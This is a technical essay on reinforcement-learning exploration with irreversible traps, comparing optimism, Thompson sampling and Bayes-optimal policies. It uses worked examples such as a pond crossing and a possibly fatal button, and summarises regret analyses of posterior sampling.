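# Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal exploration when some hypotheses predict catastrophe

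## Unknown environments, traps and three rules for choosing an action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, usually a computer program, can learn to act well from the results of its own actions. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start it does not know how the environment will respond, so it faces what *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) calls the exploration-exploitation trade-off. When the agent tries an unfamiliar action, it gains information but gives up the reward that a familiar one would have brought. If it takes only familiar actions, it may never find anything better.

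Some losses from exploration are permanent. A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Yet nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or tacitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Three well-known rules for choosing actions (optimism, Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal policy) handle this danger differently.

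### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a complete candidate description of how the environment responds to actions. It gives the probability of each possible next observation, for every history of actions and observations and every possible next action. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which assigns each one a probability before any evidence, and updates these probabilities as observations come in.

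A walker wants to cross a frozen pond and believes the ice is either thick, with probability 0.9, or thin, with probability 0.1. The walker may tap the ice once with a stick from the bank. Thick ice creaks under a tap with probability 0.2, and thin ice with probability 0.8. The walker taps, and the ice creaks. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of a creak under that hypothesis, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for thick ice and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for thin, and then divides both by their sum, 0.26. The walker's probability for thin ice rises from 0.1 to 0.31.

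The revised probabilities are the posterior. In the notation of Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, with $w(\nu)$ for the prior probability of hypothesis $\nu$ and $h$ for the history so far,

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

The $\xi$ in the denominator is the mixture, the predictive distribution we get by averaging all hypotheses, each weighted by its probability. In the pond example, the mixture gave the creak a probability of 0.26, which differs from the probability under either hypothesis.

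Bayes' rule changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if they disagree about something the agent has observed. If two hypotheses agree about the whole shore and differ only about the middle of the pond, their relative probability stays the same however long the walker stays on the shore.

### Rewards, regret and traps

In most of this literature each hypothesis is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states $\mathcal S$, a set of actions $\mathcal A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and the expected reward $r(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

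$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

A reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about nine tenths as much if $\gamma$ is 0.99. As a rough guide, the agent's choices depend mainly on rewards within the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ for the expected return from history $h$ onwards if hypothesis $\nu$ is true and the agent follows $\pi$. The best policy for $\nu$ is $\pi^*_\nu$, and its value is $V^*_\nu(h)$. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a policy that knew the true environment $\mu$ from the start:

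$$\mathrm{Reg}_\mu(\pi) = V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu,$$

where both values count from the first step. Bayesian regret averages this over the prior. The starting point of the comparison matters a good deal. Measured from the first step, an early disaster goes on adding to the regret for as long as the agent runs, whereas a comparison that begins again from wherever the agent has landed would forgive it.

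A trap is a state or set of states in which an agent can never regain the value it lost by entering. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives about the smallest possible example. In state $s_1$, action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in $s_1$, while action $b$ moves it to state $s_2$, where every reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps $a$ and $b$, and the agent cannot observe which environment it is in before its first move.

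It follows that no algorithm does well in both. Let $p$ be the probability that an algorithm's first action is $a$. In the first environment the agent falls into the trap at once with probability $1-p$, in the second with probability $p$, and one of these numbers is at least one half. The reward on offer after the first step is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so in at least one of the two environments the regret is at least half of that. The bound grows in proportion to the agent's horizon, which is what Kosoy means by linear regret. Plaut and colleagues call a similar dilemma "Heaven or Hell": one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without prior knowledge cannot tell which is which. (The step into Heaven is just as irreversible as the step into Hell. Irreversibility alone does not make a trap.)

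Restarts solve the problem. If somebody puts Kosoy's agent back in $s_1$ every hundred steps, the agent can try $b$, lose at most the rest of that hundred, and avoid $b$ from then on. Without restarts, the agent learns about the trap only by falling into it, when it can no longer use the knowledge to choose better. Much of the theory instead assumes ergodicity, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, explain as the property that a suitable policy can reach every state from every other. Such an environment contains no real danger, since the agent can always return to where it was. An agent that has neither restarts nor ergodicity depends on its prior, on outside help, or on safe evidence, such as the walker gets by tapping the ice from the bank.

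Small risks also add up. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on measuring how agents cope without resets, writes the probability of still being in a recoverable state after $t$ steps as the product of $(1-\varepsilon_\tau)$, where $\varepsilon_\tau$ is the risk of an irreversible transition at step $\tau$. At a constant risk of one in a thousand, this probability is 0.37 after a thousand steps and below 0.01 after five thousand. Any rule that keeps experimenting with dangerous actions at a steady rate therefore has no chance of keeping the agent in a recoverable state forever. But if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, and no single step is certain to be fatal, the product stays above zero and the agent has some chance of surviving forever. The paper's conclusion that an agent without resets inevitably ends up stuck whenever it cannot avoid such hazards completely is thus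 a little too strong.

### The three rules

Suppose the agent has seen history $h$ and holds the posterior $w(\cdot \mid h)$.

Optimism is the rule of acting as if the most favourable hypothesis still considered plausible were true. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, state it for any finite class of environments as a joint maximization over policies and hypotheses:

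$$(\pi^{\text{opt}}, \nu^{\text{opt}}) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\ \nu \in \mathcal M_h} V^\pi_\nu(h),$$

where $\mathcal M_h$ is the set of hypotheses that have survived the evidence. If the environments are deterministic, the agent strikes out every hypothesis that an observation contradicts, and it keeps its chosen hypothesis until that one goes too. With random environments a flat contradiction may never come. The agent then drops a hypothesis once the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fixed fraction of what the best-fitting hypothesis assigns, and it chooses afresh at every step. Apart from this cut, probabilities play no part in the choice of hypothesis: a survivor with a posterior weight of 0.01 competes on equal terms with one at 0.98. Algorithms for MDPs often implement the same idea by adding a bonus to the value of each state and action, larger where the agent has less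 data.

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, replaces the maximization over hypotheses with a random draw:

$$\rho \sim w(\cdot \mid h), \qquad \text{then follow } \pi^*_\rho \text{ for a while, and draw again.}$$

Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. There is only one state, and the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms with unknown success rates. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the rule with three arms. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the best average, would probably pull the first arm forever. Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest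 draw, so it selects the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. These are also the posterior probabilities that each arm is the best. An optimistic agent would always choose the third arm for as long as it considered a success rate above 0.6 plausible for that arm.

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to MDPs. The agent draws a whole MDP from the posterior at the start of each trial and follows the best policy for that MDP until the next draw. Strens argued that keeping the same hypothesis over many steps makes exploration coherent. Reaching a distant part of a maze takes a run of consistent moves, and an agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step may never get there. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the method its current name, posterior sampling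 for reinforcement learning (PSRL). They sampled one MDP per fixed-length episode and proved the first bounds on the method's regret.

The Bayes-optimal policy does not select a hypothesis at all. It is the policy with the highest value on average over the posterior:

$$\pi^{\text{Bayes}} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, V^\pi_\nu(h).$$

The sum equals the value of $\pi$ in the mixture, so the rule is equivalent to planning in $\xi$. The agent must choose a single policy for all the hypotheses, and a heavy loss under one of them counts against the policy in proportion to that hypothesis's probability. The policy may depend on the history, so the maximization covers plans such as "tap, then cross if the ice is silent", and the average includes the effect of whatever the agent will learn on the way. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example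 of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how the car grips, although this slows the first lap.

Writers disagree about how the second and third rules relate. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) presents Thompson sampling as a simple approximation to the policy that is optimal given the agent's beliefs. Osband and colleagues write that PSRL is "neither Bayes-optimal, nor a direct approximation". The formulas support Osband and colleagues. After a draw, the agent plans as if the sampled hypothesis were certain, so it has no reason to give up reward for information and would never tap the ice. It learns only as a by-product of acting on hypotheses that may be wrong.

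### Planning over beliefs

To compute the Bayes-optimal policy, one can turn the learning problem into a larger planning problem. The Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) has states that pair the physical state $s$ with the agent's current beliefs $b$, a probability for each hypothesis. An action can change both parts. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

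$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big).$$

Here $b'$ is $b$ updated by Bayes' rule after the move from $s$ to $s'$, and $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ is the mixture's prediction, which equals $\sum_\nu b(\nu)\,P_\nu(s' \mid s,a)$ for a finite set of hypotheses.

The equation applies to the pond if the sound of the tap counts as part of the next state. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 10, staying on the bank 0, and falling through −40, which represents the loss of everything the walker would have gained in later life. Crossing at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A tap earns nothing and leaves the walker on the bank, but it changes $b$. With probability 0.26 the ice creaks, and crossing is then worth about −5.4, so the walker stays on the bank. With probability 0.74 the ice is silent, the probability of thin ice falls to 0.027, and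 crossing is worth about 8.65. Tapping first is therefore worth 0.74 × 8.65 = 6.4, times $\gamma$ for the delay, which is better than crossing at once if $\gamma$ exceeds 0.78.

Leaving the delay aside, the tap adds 1.4 to the walker's expected return. This gain from learning something before deciding is the tap's value of information. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines it for a BAMDP state as the value of the physical state given what the agent now knows, minus its value given the agent's initial beliefs. A particular piece of bad news can have negative value under this definition, but the average over all possible observations is never negative. Information that changes no decision has no value. The paper's example is an agent that watches television and learns plenty that never helps it earn reward.

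The same paper describes a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where food is certain, near a bush that has richer food with probability 0.1. A patient caterpillar checks the bush, while one that discounts the future steeply eats where it is and never learns what the bush holds. Both behaviors are Bayes-optimal. Knowing the true environment has no value for its own sake under this rule, so an agent that follows it may never learn which environment it is in.

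The name Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP) comes from Duff's 2002 dissertation, *Optimal learning*, on procedures for computing such policies, though Lidayan and colleagues trace the formalism to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and Martin in 1967. Early on, Duff and Barto called the exact problem intractable in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, and Strens turned to sampling because the exact solution requires an intractable integral over courses of action. In a BAMDP, the number of belief states a planner may have to consider grows with each step it looks ahead.

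Thompson sampling takes much less computation, since each draw leaves only one ordinary MDP to solve. It is less clear whether it is also safer than optimism. An optimistic agent is drawn to untried states because some plausible hypothesis will often rate them above everything familiar, and the maximization ignores the hypotheses under which those states are fatal. Thompson sampling draws the fatal hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. In the other draws, however, the agent acts with full confidence on a hypothesis under which an untried state is safe and perhaps excellent. Repeated draws give it more chances to enter a trap, and one visit is enough for catastrophe. Does sampling a hypothesis remove optimism's attraction to unknown and possibly fatal states, or does it only randomize that attraction and spread it over time?

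## A single action that may be fatal

We can largely answer this with a problem that has only one real choice. An agent has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and no information. It also has a button that it can press once. With probability $1-p$ the button is good, and the agent receives 1 at every step from the press onwards. With probability $p$ the button is fatal, and the agent receives 0 forever after pressing it. The agent cannot undo a press. It knows $p$ but not which kind of button it has.

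We multiply every return by $1-\gamma$ to simplify the arithmetic, which turns it into an average reward per step. A lifetime of safe actions is then worth 0.5, pressing a good button immediately is worth 1, and pressing a fatal one immediately is worth 0. We call the agent dead once it has pressed a fatal button.

An optimistic agent considers the best result available under each hypothesis. If the button is good, the agent can get 1 by pressing it, and if the button is fatal, the agent can still get 0.5 by not pressing it. So it acts as if the button were good and presses at once, even at $p=0.99$, because no observation has yet counted against the good hypothesis. Its expected value is $1-p$, and it dies with probability $p$.

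The Bayes-optimal agent compares $1-p$, the expected value of pressing, with 0.5. It has no reason to delay, since the safe action never changes its beliefs. It therefore presses at once if $p$ is below 0.5 and never presses if $p$ is above 0.5.

Suppose first that a Thompson sampling agent draws one hypothesis and keeps it for life. With probability $1-p$ it draws "good" and presses the button, which then kills it with probability $p$. It therefore dies with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than a quarter. With probability $p$ it draws "fatal" and takes the safe action forever, so its value is $(1-p)^2+0.5p$. At $p=0.99$ this agent dies in just under 1% of lives, while the optimist dies in 99%. If Thompson sampling drew only once, it would be far safer than optimism when $p$ is high.

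### What redrawing does

Thompson sampling does not stop there, because the agent draws again. The safe action teaches it nothing, so every new draw comes from the same probabilities as the last one. The agent avoids the button through $k$ draws only if all of them come out "fatal", which has probability $p^k$. It follows that

$$\Pr(\text{dead after } k \text{ draws}) = p\,(1-p^k),$$

and this tends to $p$, the same as for optimism. At $p=0.99$ the probability of being dead is about 0.09 after ten draws, 0.63 after a hundred and 0.98 after five hundred.

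After drawing "fatal", the agent takes the safe action until the next draw and then reconsiders. But a single "good" draw, however many "fatal" draws came before it, leads the agent to take the possibly fatal action, and after that it has nothing left to reconsider.

The delay is still worth something to an agent that discounts the future. Let $V$ be the value of a Thompson sampler that redraws at every step. With probability $1-p$ it presses, which is worth $1-p$ on average. With probability $p$ it collects 0.5 for one step and then faces the same problem again:

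$$V = (1-p)^2 + p\,\big[0.5(1-\gamma) + \gamma V\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{(1-p)^2 + 0.5\,p\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma p}.$$

The table gives the values for $\gamma=0.99$, with the probability of eventually dying in brackets.

| Rule | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.6$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.900 (0.10) | 0.400 (0.60) | 0.010 (0.99) |
| Thompson sampling, one draw for life | 0.860 (0.09) | 0.460 (0.24) | 0.495 (0.01) |
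| Thompson sampling, new draw at every step | 0.900 (0.10) | 0.401 (0.60) | 0.254 (0.99) |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 0.900 (0.10) | 0.500 (0) | 0.500 (0) |

At $p=0.1$ and $p=0.6$, the redrawing agent does about as well as an optimist. It does much better only at $p=0.99$, because it then takes a hundred draws on average to press, which is about the effective horizon of an agent with $\gamma=0.99$. A more patient agent gains less from the delay. At $p=0.99$, the value falls from 0.455 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 0.254 at $\gamma=0.99$, 0.054 at $\gamma=0.999$ and 0.015 at $\gamma=0.9999$. As $\gamma\to1$, the formula reduces to $(1-p)^2/(1-p)=1-p$, which is exactly the optimist's value.

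We can also write $V$ as a weighted average of $1-p$, the value of pressing at once, and 0.5, the value of never pressing. The weight on pressing is $(1-p)/(1-\gamma p)$. So in this problem the value of Thompson sampling lies between that of the optimist and that of an agent that never presses. The Bayes-optimal agent picks the better of these two policies, so Thompson sampling can never beat it.

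The Bayes-optimal agent can still take large risks. At $p=0.1$ it presses immediately and dies 10% of the time, as the optimist does. At $p=0.49$ it accepts a 49% chance of death to raise its expected reward from 0.50 to 0.51, while a Thompson sampler with a single lifelong draw would die only 25% of the time. Anyone who finds this gamble unacceptable must think that death is worse than a reward of 0 forever, and has to set the rewards accordingly.

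Leike and colleagues let the agent follow each sampled hypothesis for one effective horizon before redrawing, meaning enough steps to contain nearly all of the discounted weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, 459 steps contain 99% of the weight. Replacing $\gamma$ with $\gamma^{459}$ in the formula gives a value of 0.495 at $p=0.99$, as good as a single lifelong draw. The probability of being dead after a hundred draws is still 0.63, but those draws now take almost 46,000 steps, and discounting makes anything that happens so late count for almost nothing in the value at the start.

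However, redrawing less often can be more dangerous, because the persistence that helps an agent explore can also take it to distant traps. Strens recommended keeping a draw for many steps because an agent needs a run of consistent moves to reach distant places. Russo and colleagues showed that if the reward lies at one of the two ends of a chain, each $N$ steps from the start, an agent that redraws at every step takes at least $2^N$ episodes on average to collect its first reward. Suppose the button is at the end of such a corridor and the safe action gives a reward only at the start. At $p=0.99$, an agent that redraws at every step will nearly always turn back after a step or two, whereas an agent that keeps its draw will walk all the way to the button the first time it draws "good".

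Repeated sampling keeps acting on unlikely hypotheses, which is an advantage when mistakes do little harm. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) has an example close to a reversible button. One arm of a bandit is known to succeed half the time, and the other succeeds with probability 3/4 or 1/4. Consider any deterministic rule whose choice depends only on the current posterior. If it chooses the known arm at some posterior, it learns nothing, so it stays there forever, even when the other arm is better. If it never chooses the known arm, it stays with the other arm even when that one is worse. Either way, its regret grows in proportion to time. An agent that randomizes keeps some probability of trying the unknown arm until the evidence shows which arm is better. With the fatal button, continuing to act on an unlikely hypothesis eventually kills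 the agent.

### The size of the loss

Suppose a fatal button pays $-L$ per step instead of 0. Write the gain from a good press as $1-0.5=0.5$ and the loss from a fatal one as $0.5+L$, both compared with the safe action. The Bayes-optimal agent presses if $(1-p)\times\text{gain}$ exceeds $p\times\text{loss}$, that is, if

$$p < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}}.$$

With a loss of 0.5, the threshold is one half, as before. It drops to 0.09 for a loss of 5, 0.01 for a loss of 50, and 0.0005 for a loss of 1,000.

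Thompson sampling has no such threshold, since the agent picks each action with the probability that it is optimal. Under the good hypothesis the best action is to press, and under the fatal one it is to stay away, whatever the value of $L$. At $p=0.1$ the agent therefore presses with probability 0.9 at its first draw whether the loss is 0.5 or 1,000. With a loss of 50, its expected value is about −4 per step, and the Bayes-optimal agent gets 0.5 by doing nothing. Optimism has the same defect. (Both rules also depend on treating "good" and "fatal" as separate hypotheses, which makes no difference to the Bayes-optimal agent.)

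A Thompson sampler also ignores the size of the gain. It would press the button just as readily if the good button yielded 0.501 per step. Leike and colleagues give a bandit example that shows this without a trap. One arm always yields $1-\varepsilon$. Among $n$ other arms, one yields 1 and the rest yield 0, but the agent does not know which. Thompson sampling never pulls the nearly perfect arm, since under every hypothesis some other arm is slightly better, and it tries about $n/2$ arms before it finds the best one. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it loses about 50 units of reward over a hundred steps, while the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the sure arm and loses 0.1.

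A similar problem comes up when time is short. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler at a slot machine with many arms, whose friends may arrive at any moment to take him away. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he should settle for the best arm he has found, but Thompson sampling would have him keep trying others. They mention a variant, satisficing Thompson sampling, that aims only for an action close enough to the best. It would help with a button that offers a tiny improvement, but not with one that offers a large improvement and threatens a larger loss, because the tolerance only limits how much reward the agent will forgo and doesn't account for the harm an action might do.

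*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with this structure. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world the better-looking arm is trapped, meaning that it also sometimes pays −1,000. The reported regrets imply that each run had a hundred pulls and that about one in a hundred pulls of the trapped arm caused a catastrophe. When 99% of worlds were risky and the agents knew it, a greedy Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs and Thompson sampling in 7.5%. The reported rates are all multiples of 0.005, which suggests 200 runs per condition. The counts would then be 8 and 15, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in median regret is clearer, at 9.6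 for the greedy agent and 28.8 for Thompson sampling, which correspond to one and three pulls of the trapped arm.

The agent samples a safe world only about once in a hundred draws, so this can explain only a few of the extra pulls. Most of the extra pulls probably came from draws that mixed up the two arms. In either case, the agent acted on the draw without weighing how much harm a mistake would do.

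When Aryal and colleagues gave the agents a badly wrong prior, with only a 1% probability that the world was risky, the difference disappeared, and catastrophe ended 65% of runs for the greedy agent and 64.5% for Thompson sampling. Randomizing among hypotheses gave almost no protection once the dangerous ones had little weight. A third agent did not assign probabilities to the world being safe or risky, and judged each arm by the worse of the two cases. Only 4% of its runs ended in catastrophe, and it did not need a correct prior. In worlds that were nearly always safe, however, its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy agent and 1.6 for Thompson sampling, because it spent almost the entire run on the poorer arm.

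Restricting the Thompson sampler's actions can also make it account for the size of the loss. Russo and colleagues suggest allowing only actions whose expected reward reaches a fixed baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, and expected reward measured over the agent's whole life, the original button is off limits whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5, which is the Bayes-optimal threshold. This result comes entirely from the restriction, since the draw still ignores the size of the loss. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) describes a stricter version, which allows an action only if its worst result over the plausible hypotheses is close to the best guaranteed result. That agent would refuse the button even at $p=0.05$, as long as it considered "fatal" plausible. Its regret would still look low, because regret is measured against the best cautious action, so refusing a good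 button doesn't add to it.

### A test that neither rule buys

We can add a third action, a test that reveals whether the button is good or fatal in exchange for a one-off loss of reward. The loss, $c$, is in the same average units as everything else. At $\gamma=0.99$, $c=0.05$ is a single loss of 5, equal to the reward from ten steps of the safe action.

After the test, an agent presses a good button and leaves a fatal one alone. Ignoring the short delay, this is worth

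$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times 0.5 - c = 1 - 0.5p - c.$$

Without the test, the Bayes-optimal agent gets $1-p$ or 0.5, whichever is larger. The value of information is how much more it gets with the test, before subtracting what it gives up to run it. This is $0.5p$ if $p$ is below one half and $0.5(1-p)$ if it is above. At $p=0.1$ the agent will give up at most about 0.05 for the test. It will give up the most, 0.25, at $p=0.5$, where it is least sure what to do. At $p=0.99$ the test is worth only 0.005, because the agent would leave the button alone anyway and the test will almost certainly confirm that choice.

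An agent that uses optimism or Thompson sampling never buys the test, however small the fee, for the same reason that a Thompson sampler would never tap the ice. The best plan is to press the button at once if it is good and to take the safe action if it is fatal, and neither plan includes the test. A planner that averages over its hypotheses but holds its beliefs fixed while it looks ahead never buys the test either.

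The test also changes how the Bayes-optimal agent compares with the others. At $p=0.1$ and without a test, all three rules press and run a 10% risk of death, though the Thompson sampler may press a step later. With a test that reduces reward by 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent's value rises from 0.90 to 0.94 and its risk of death falls to zero, while the other two keep a value of 0.90 and a 10% risk of death. At $p=0.6$ the gap in value is wider, 0.69 against 0.40. The Bayes-optimal policy is safer in this problem mostly because it gives up some reward to get evidence. An agent with no safe source of evidence has to risk death or abstain.

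Thompson sampling can neglect useful tests even when there are no traps, and the clearest examples in the literature are bandits without any. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* gives one with $K$ ordinary actions, exactly one of which pays 1 while the others pay 0. A further action never pays more than 0.5, but the exact amount identifies the best action. Thompson sampling and optimism never choose this action, because it is certain not to be the best. They try the ordinary actions one by one instead, so their regret grows in proportion to $K$. An agent that takes the revealing action first identifies the best action after one step.

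More realistic cases have the same structure. A shop that recommends several products at a time can show a new customer a mixed selection and see which one the customer likes. If it knew the customer's type, it would show only products of that type, so a Thompson sampler shows one type at a time and learns more slowly, by a factor of up to the number of products on display. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes an agent looking for the one component that matters among $N$. By probing half of the candidates at once, the agent can find it in a number of steps proportional to $\log N$, while Thompson sampling, "like other optimistic approaches", needs a number proportional to $N$.

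Both works propose information-directed sampling as the remedy. It chooses actions to minimize the squared expected regret of the next step divided by the information gained about the best action. This solves the revealing-action problem, but it is a method for bandits, in which every action remains available, and it would mishandle the button unless its measure of loss were changed. Pressing reveals the truth as fully as the test does. Over a single step, pressing has an expected regret of only $0.5p$, while the test, which earns nothing on that step, has an expected regret of $1-0.5p$. The ratio therefore favours pressing at both $p=0.1$ and $p=0.6$. The calculation counts all the information from a fatal press, even though the agent can no longer use it, and includes only one step of the loss from dying.

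### When hesitation pays

So far, waiting has only delayed the Thompson sampler's risk, but it becomes more useful if the safe action is informative. Suppose that a single safe step reveals whether the button is fatal. A Thompson sampler that first draws "fatal" takes that step, learns the truth and acts correctly from then on. It can die only on its first step, so its risk of dying stays at $p(1-p)$ instead of climbing towards $p$. At $\gamma=0.99$ its value is 0.905, 0.579 and 0.500 for our three values of $p$. The optimistic agent still gets 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01, because it presses the button before it can learn anything. The Bayes-optimal agent always takes the safe step first and gets 0.946, 0.698 and 0.505.

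Weaker evidence also helps. Suppose a fatal button gives a warning with probability 0.1 on each safe step, and a good one never does. At $p=0.99$, a Thompson sampler that redraws at every step now dies with probability about 0.20 instead of 0.99, because the warning usually comes before the fatal draw. The Bayes-optimal agent's risk is still much lower. Each silent step makes "fatal" a little less likely, but it takes 44 of them to bring the probability below one half, and a fatal button stays silent that long less than once in a hundred times. The Thompson sampler risks pressing the button on every one of those steps, and it does nothing to make the warning come sooner.

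### Is optimism implicit in Thompson sampling?

Kosoy, whose two-state trap the previous section described, considers some algorithms openly optimistic and Thompson sampling implicitly so. The usual defence of optimism is that an agent will find out if its favourable assumptions are wrong, because it will receive less reward than it expected. Kosoy argues that optimism fails badly once there are traps. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes the mechanism in similar terms. Samples vary widely in unfamiliar parts of an MDP, and some assign high values there, which leads the agent to explore those parts.

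Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, make the connection precise. They call a random quantity $X$ stochastically optimistic for $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \quad \text{for every convex and increasing function } u.$$

Let $X$ be the value that a Thompson sampler expects after its draw, and $Y$ the value of the best policy in the true environment. Given the agent's history, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution, so the condition holds with equality. In the button example, $X$ and $Y$ are each 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0.5 with probability $p$. This is a rather weak kind of optimism, because the draws are only as favourable as the truth on average, and at $p=0.99$, 99% of them are pessimistic.

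The trouble appears when we ask what the agent actually receives. Osband and Van Roy split the regret into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\big(V^*_{\text{true}} - V^*_{\text{sampled}}\big)}_{\text{zero on average}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(V^*_{\text{sampled}} - V_{\text{received}}\big)}_{\text{disappointment}}.$$

For the agent with one lifelong draw, the disappointment is 1 if it draws "good" and the button is fatal, and 0 otherwise, so it averages $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.6$, the agent expects 0.70 on average but gets 0.46. In an environment that restarts every episode, each disappointment supplies data that make later ones smaller, and proofs for both optimism and posterior sampling rely on this. After a fatal press, the agent also knows for certain that the button was fatal, but it can no longer use that knowledge, so it keeps losing the same amount at every step.

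Kosoy's claim is therefore right about the two rules' long-run behaviour and shared justification, but the rules are not equally dangerous at every moment. Thompson sampling can do far better than optimism if the fatal hypothesis is very likely and the agent either redraws rarely, discounts heavily or learns something while it waits. For a patient agent that redraws often and learns nothing useful from safe experience, sampling amounts to optimism with a random delay.

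Kosoy proposes replacing plain optimism with optimism where resolving uncertainty risks only a small loss and pessimism where it risks a large one. If the agent could undo a press after one step, a fatal button would reduce average reward by only 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$, and the Bayes-optimal threshold would rise to $0.5/0.505$, or 0.990. The agent should then press even at $p=0.99$, though only by a narrow margin. Under the proposal, the agent should avoid the button if pressing it is irreversible. If a test is available, the agent should take it first and press only if the button is good.

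Kosoy sketches one way to do this. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, and the agent explores only with actions that are on every list. As evidence rules out hypotheses, more actions qualify. In the button example, only the safe action and the test are allowed at first. The agent eventually takes the test, and presses the button if the result is good. Without a test, the agent refuses the button at $p=0.01$ just as it does at $p=0.99$, and gets 0.5 where the Bayes-optimal agent would get 0.99. Kosoy presents the idea only as an approximation to Bayes-optimal behavior that may be good enough and may be easier to compute.

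## Posterior sampling with and without restarts

In the button example, the agent had only one life. Most theorems about Thompson sampling instead concern PSRL in an environment that restarts after a fixed number of steps, so an agent that dies in one episode starts the next one alive, with what it has learned. What these theorems imply about traps depends on where their proofs use the restarts.

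### The sampling identity

Let each episode last $H$ steps, and let $M^*$ be the true MDP. Before episode $k$, PSRL draws an MDP $M_k$ from the posterior. It then follows $\pi_k$, the optimal policy for $M_k$, until the episode ends. The environment then resets the agent to a starting state drawn from the same distribution every time.

Regret compares the agent with the best policy for $M^*$, which the agent doesn't know, and this makes regret awkward to analyse. Osband and colleagues got around the problem with a simple observation. The posterior describes what the history reveals about $M^*$, and $M_k$ is a draw from that same posterior. Given the history $h_k$ before episode $k$, the true and the sampled MDP therefore have the same distribution, and any quantity $g$ that depends on a single MDP has the same expected value for both:

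$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid h_k]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid h_k].$$

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* had already used this link in bandits to turn regret bounds for optimistic algorithms into bounds for posterior sampling.

Now let $g$ be the value of the best policy. The best value in the true MDP and the best value in the sampled one cancel on average, which is why the first part of the regret in the previous section was zero. Only the disappointment remains. If $\Delta_k$ is the regret in episode $k$, then

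$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k]=\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_k}_{M_k}-V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\big].$$

Both values now belong to $\pi_k$, the policy that the agent actually follows. Their difference is a sum of one-step errors along the path $s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots$ that the agent takes in the true MDP:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(r_{M_k}-r_{M^*}+\sum_{s'}\big(P_{M_k}(s')-P_{M^*}(s')\big)\,V_{k,h+1}(s')\Big)\Big].$$

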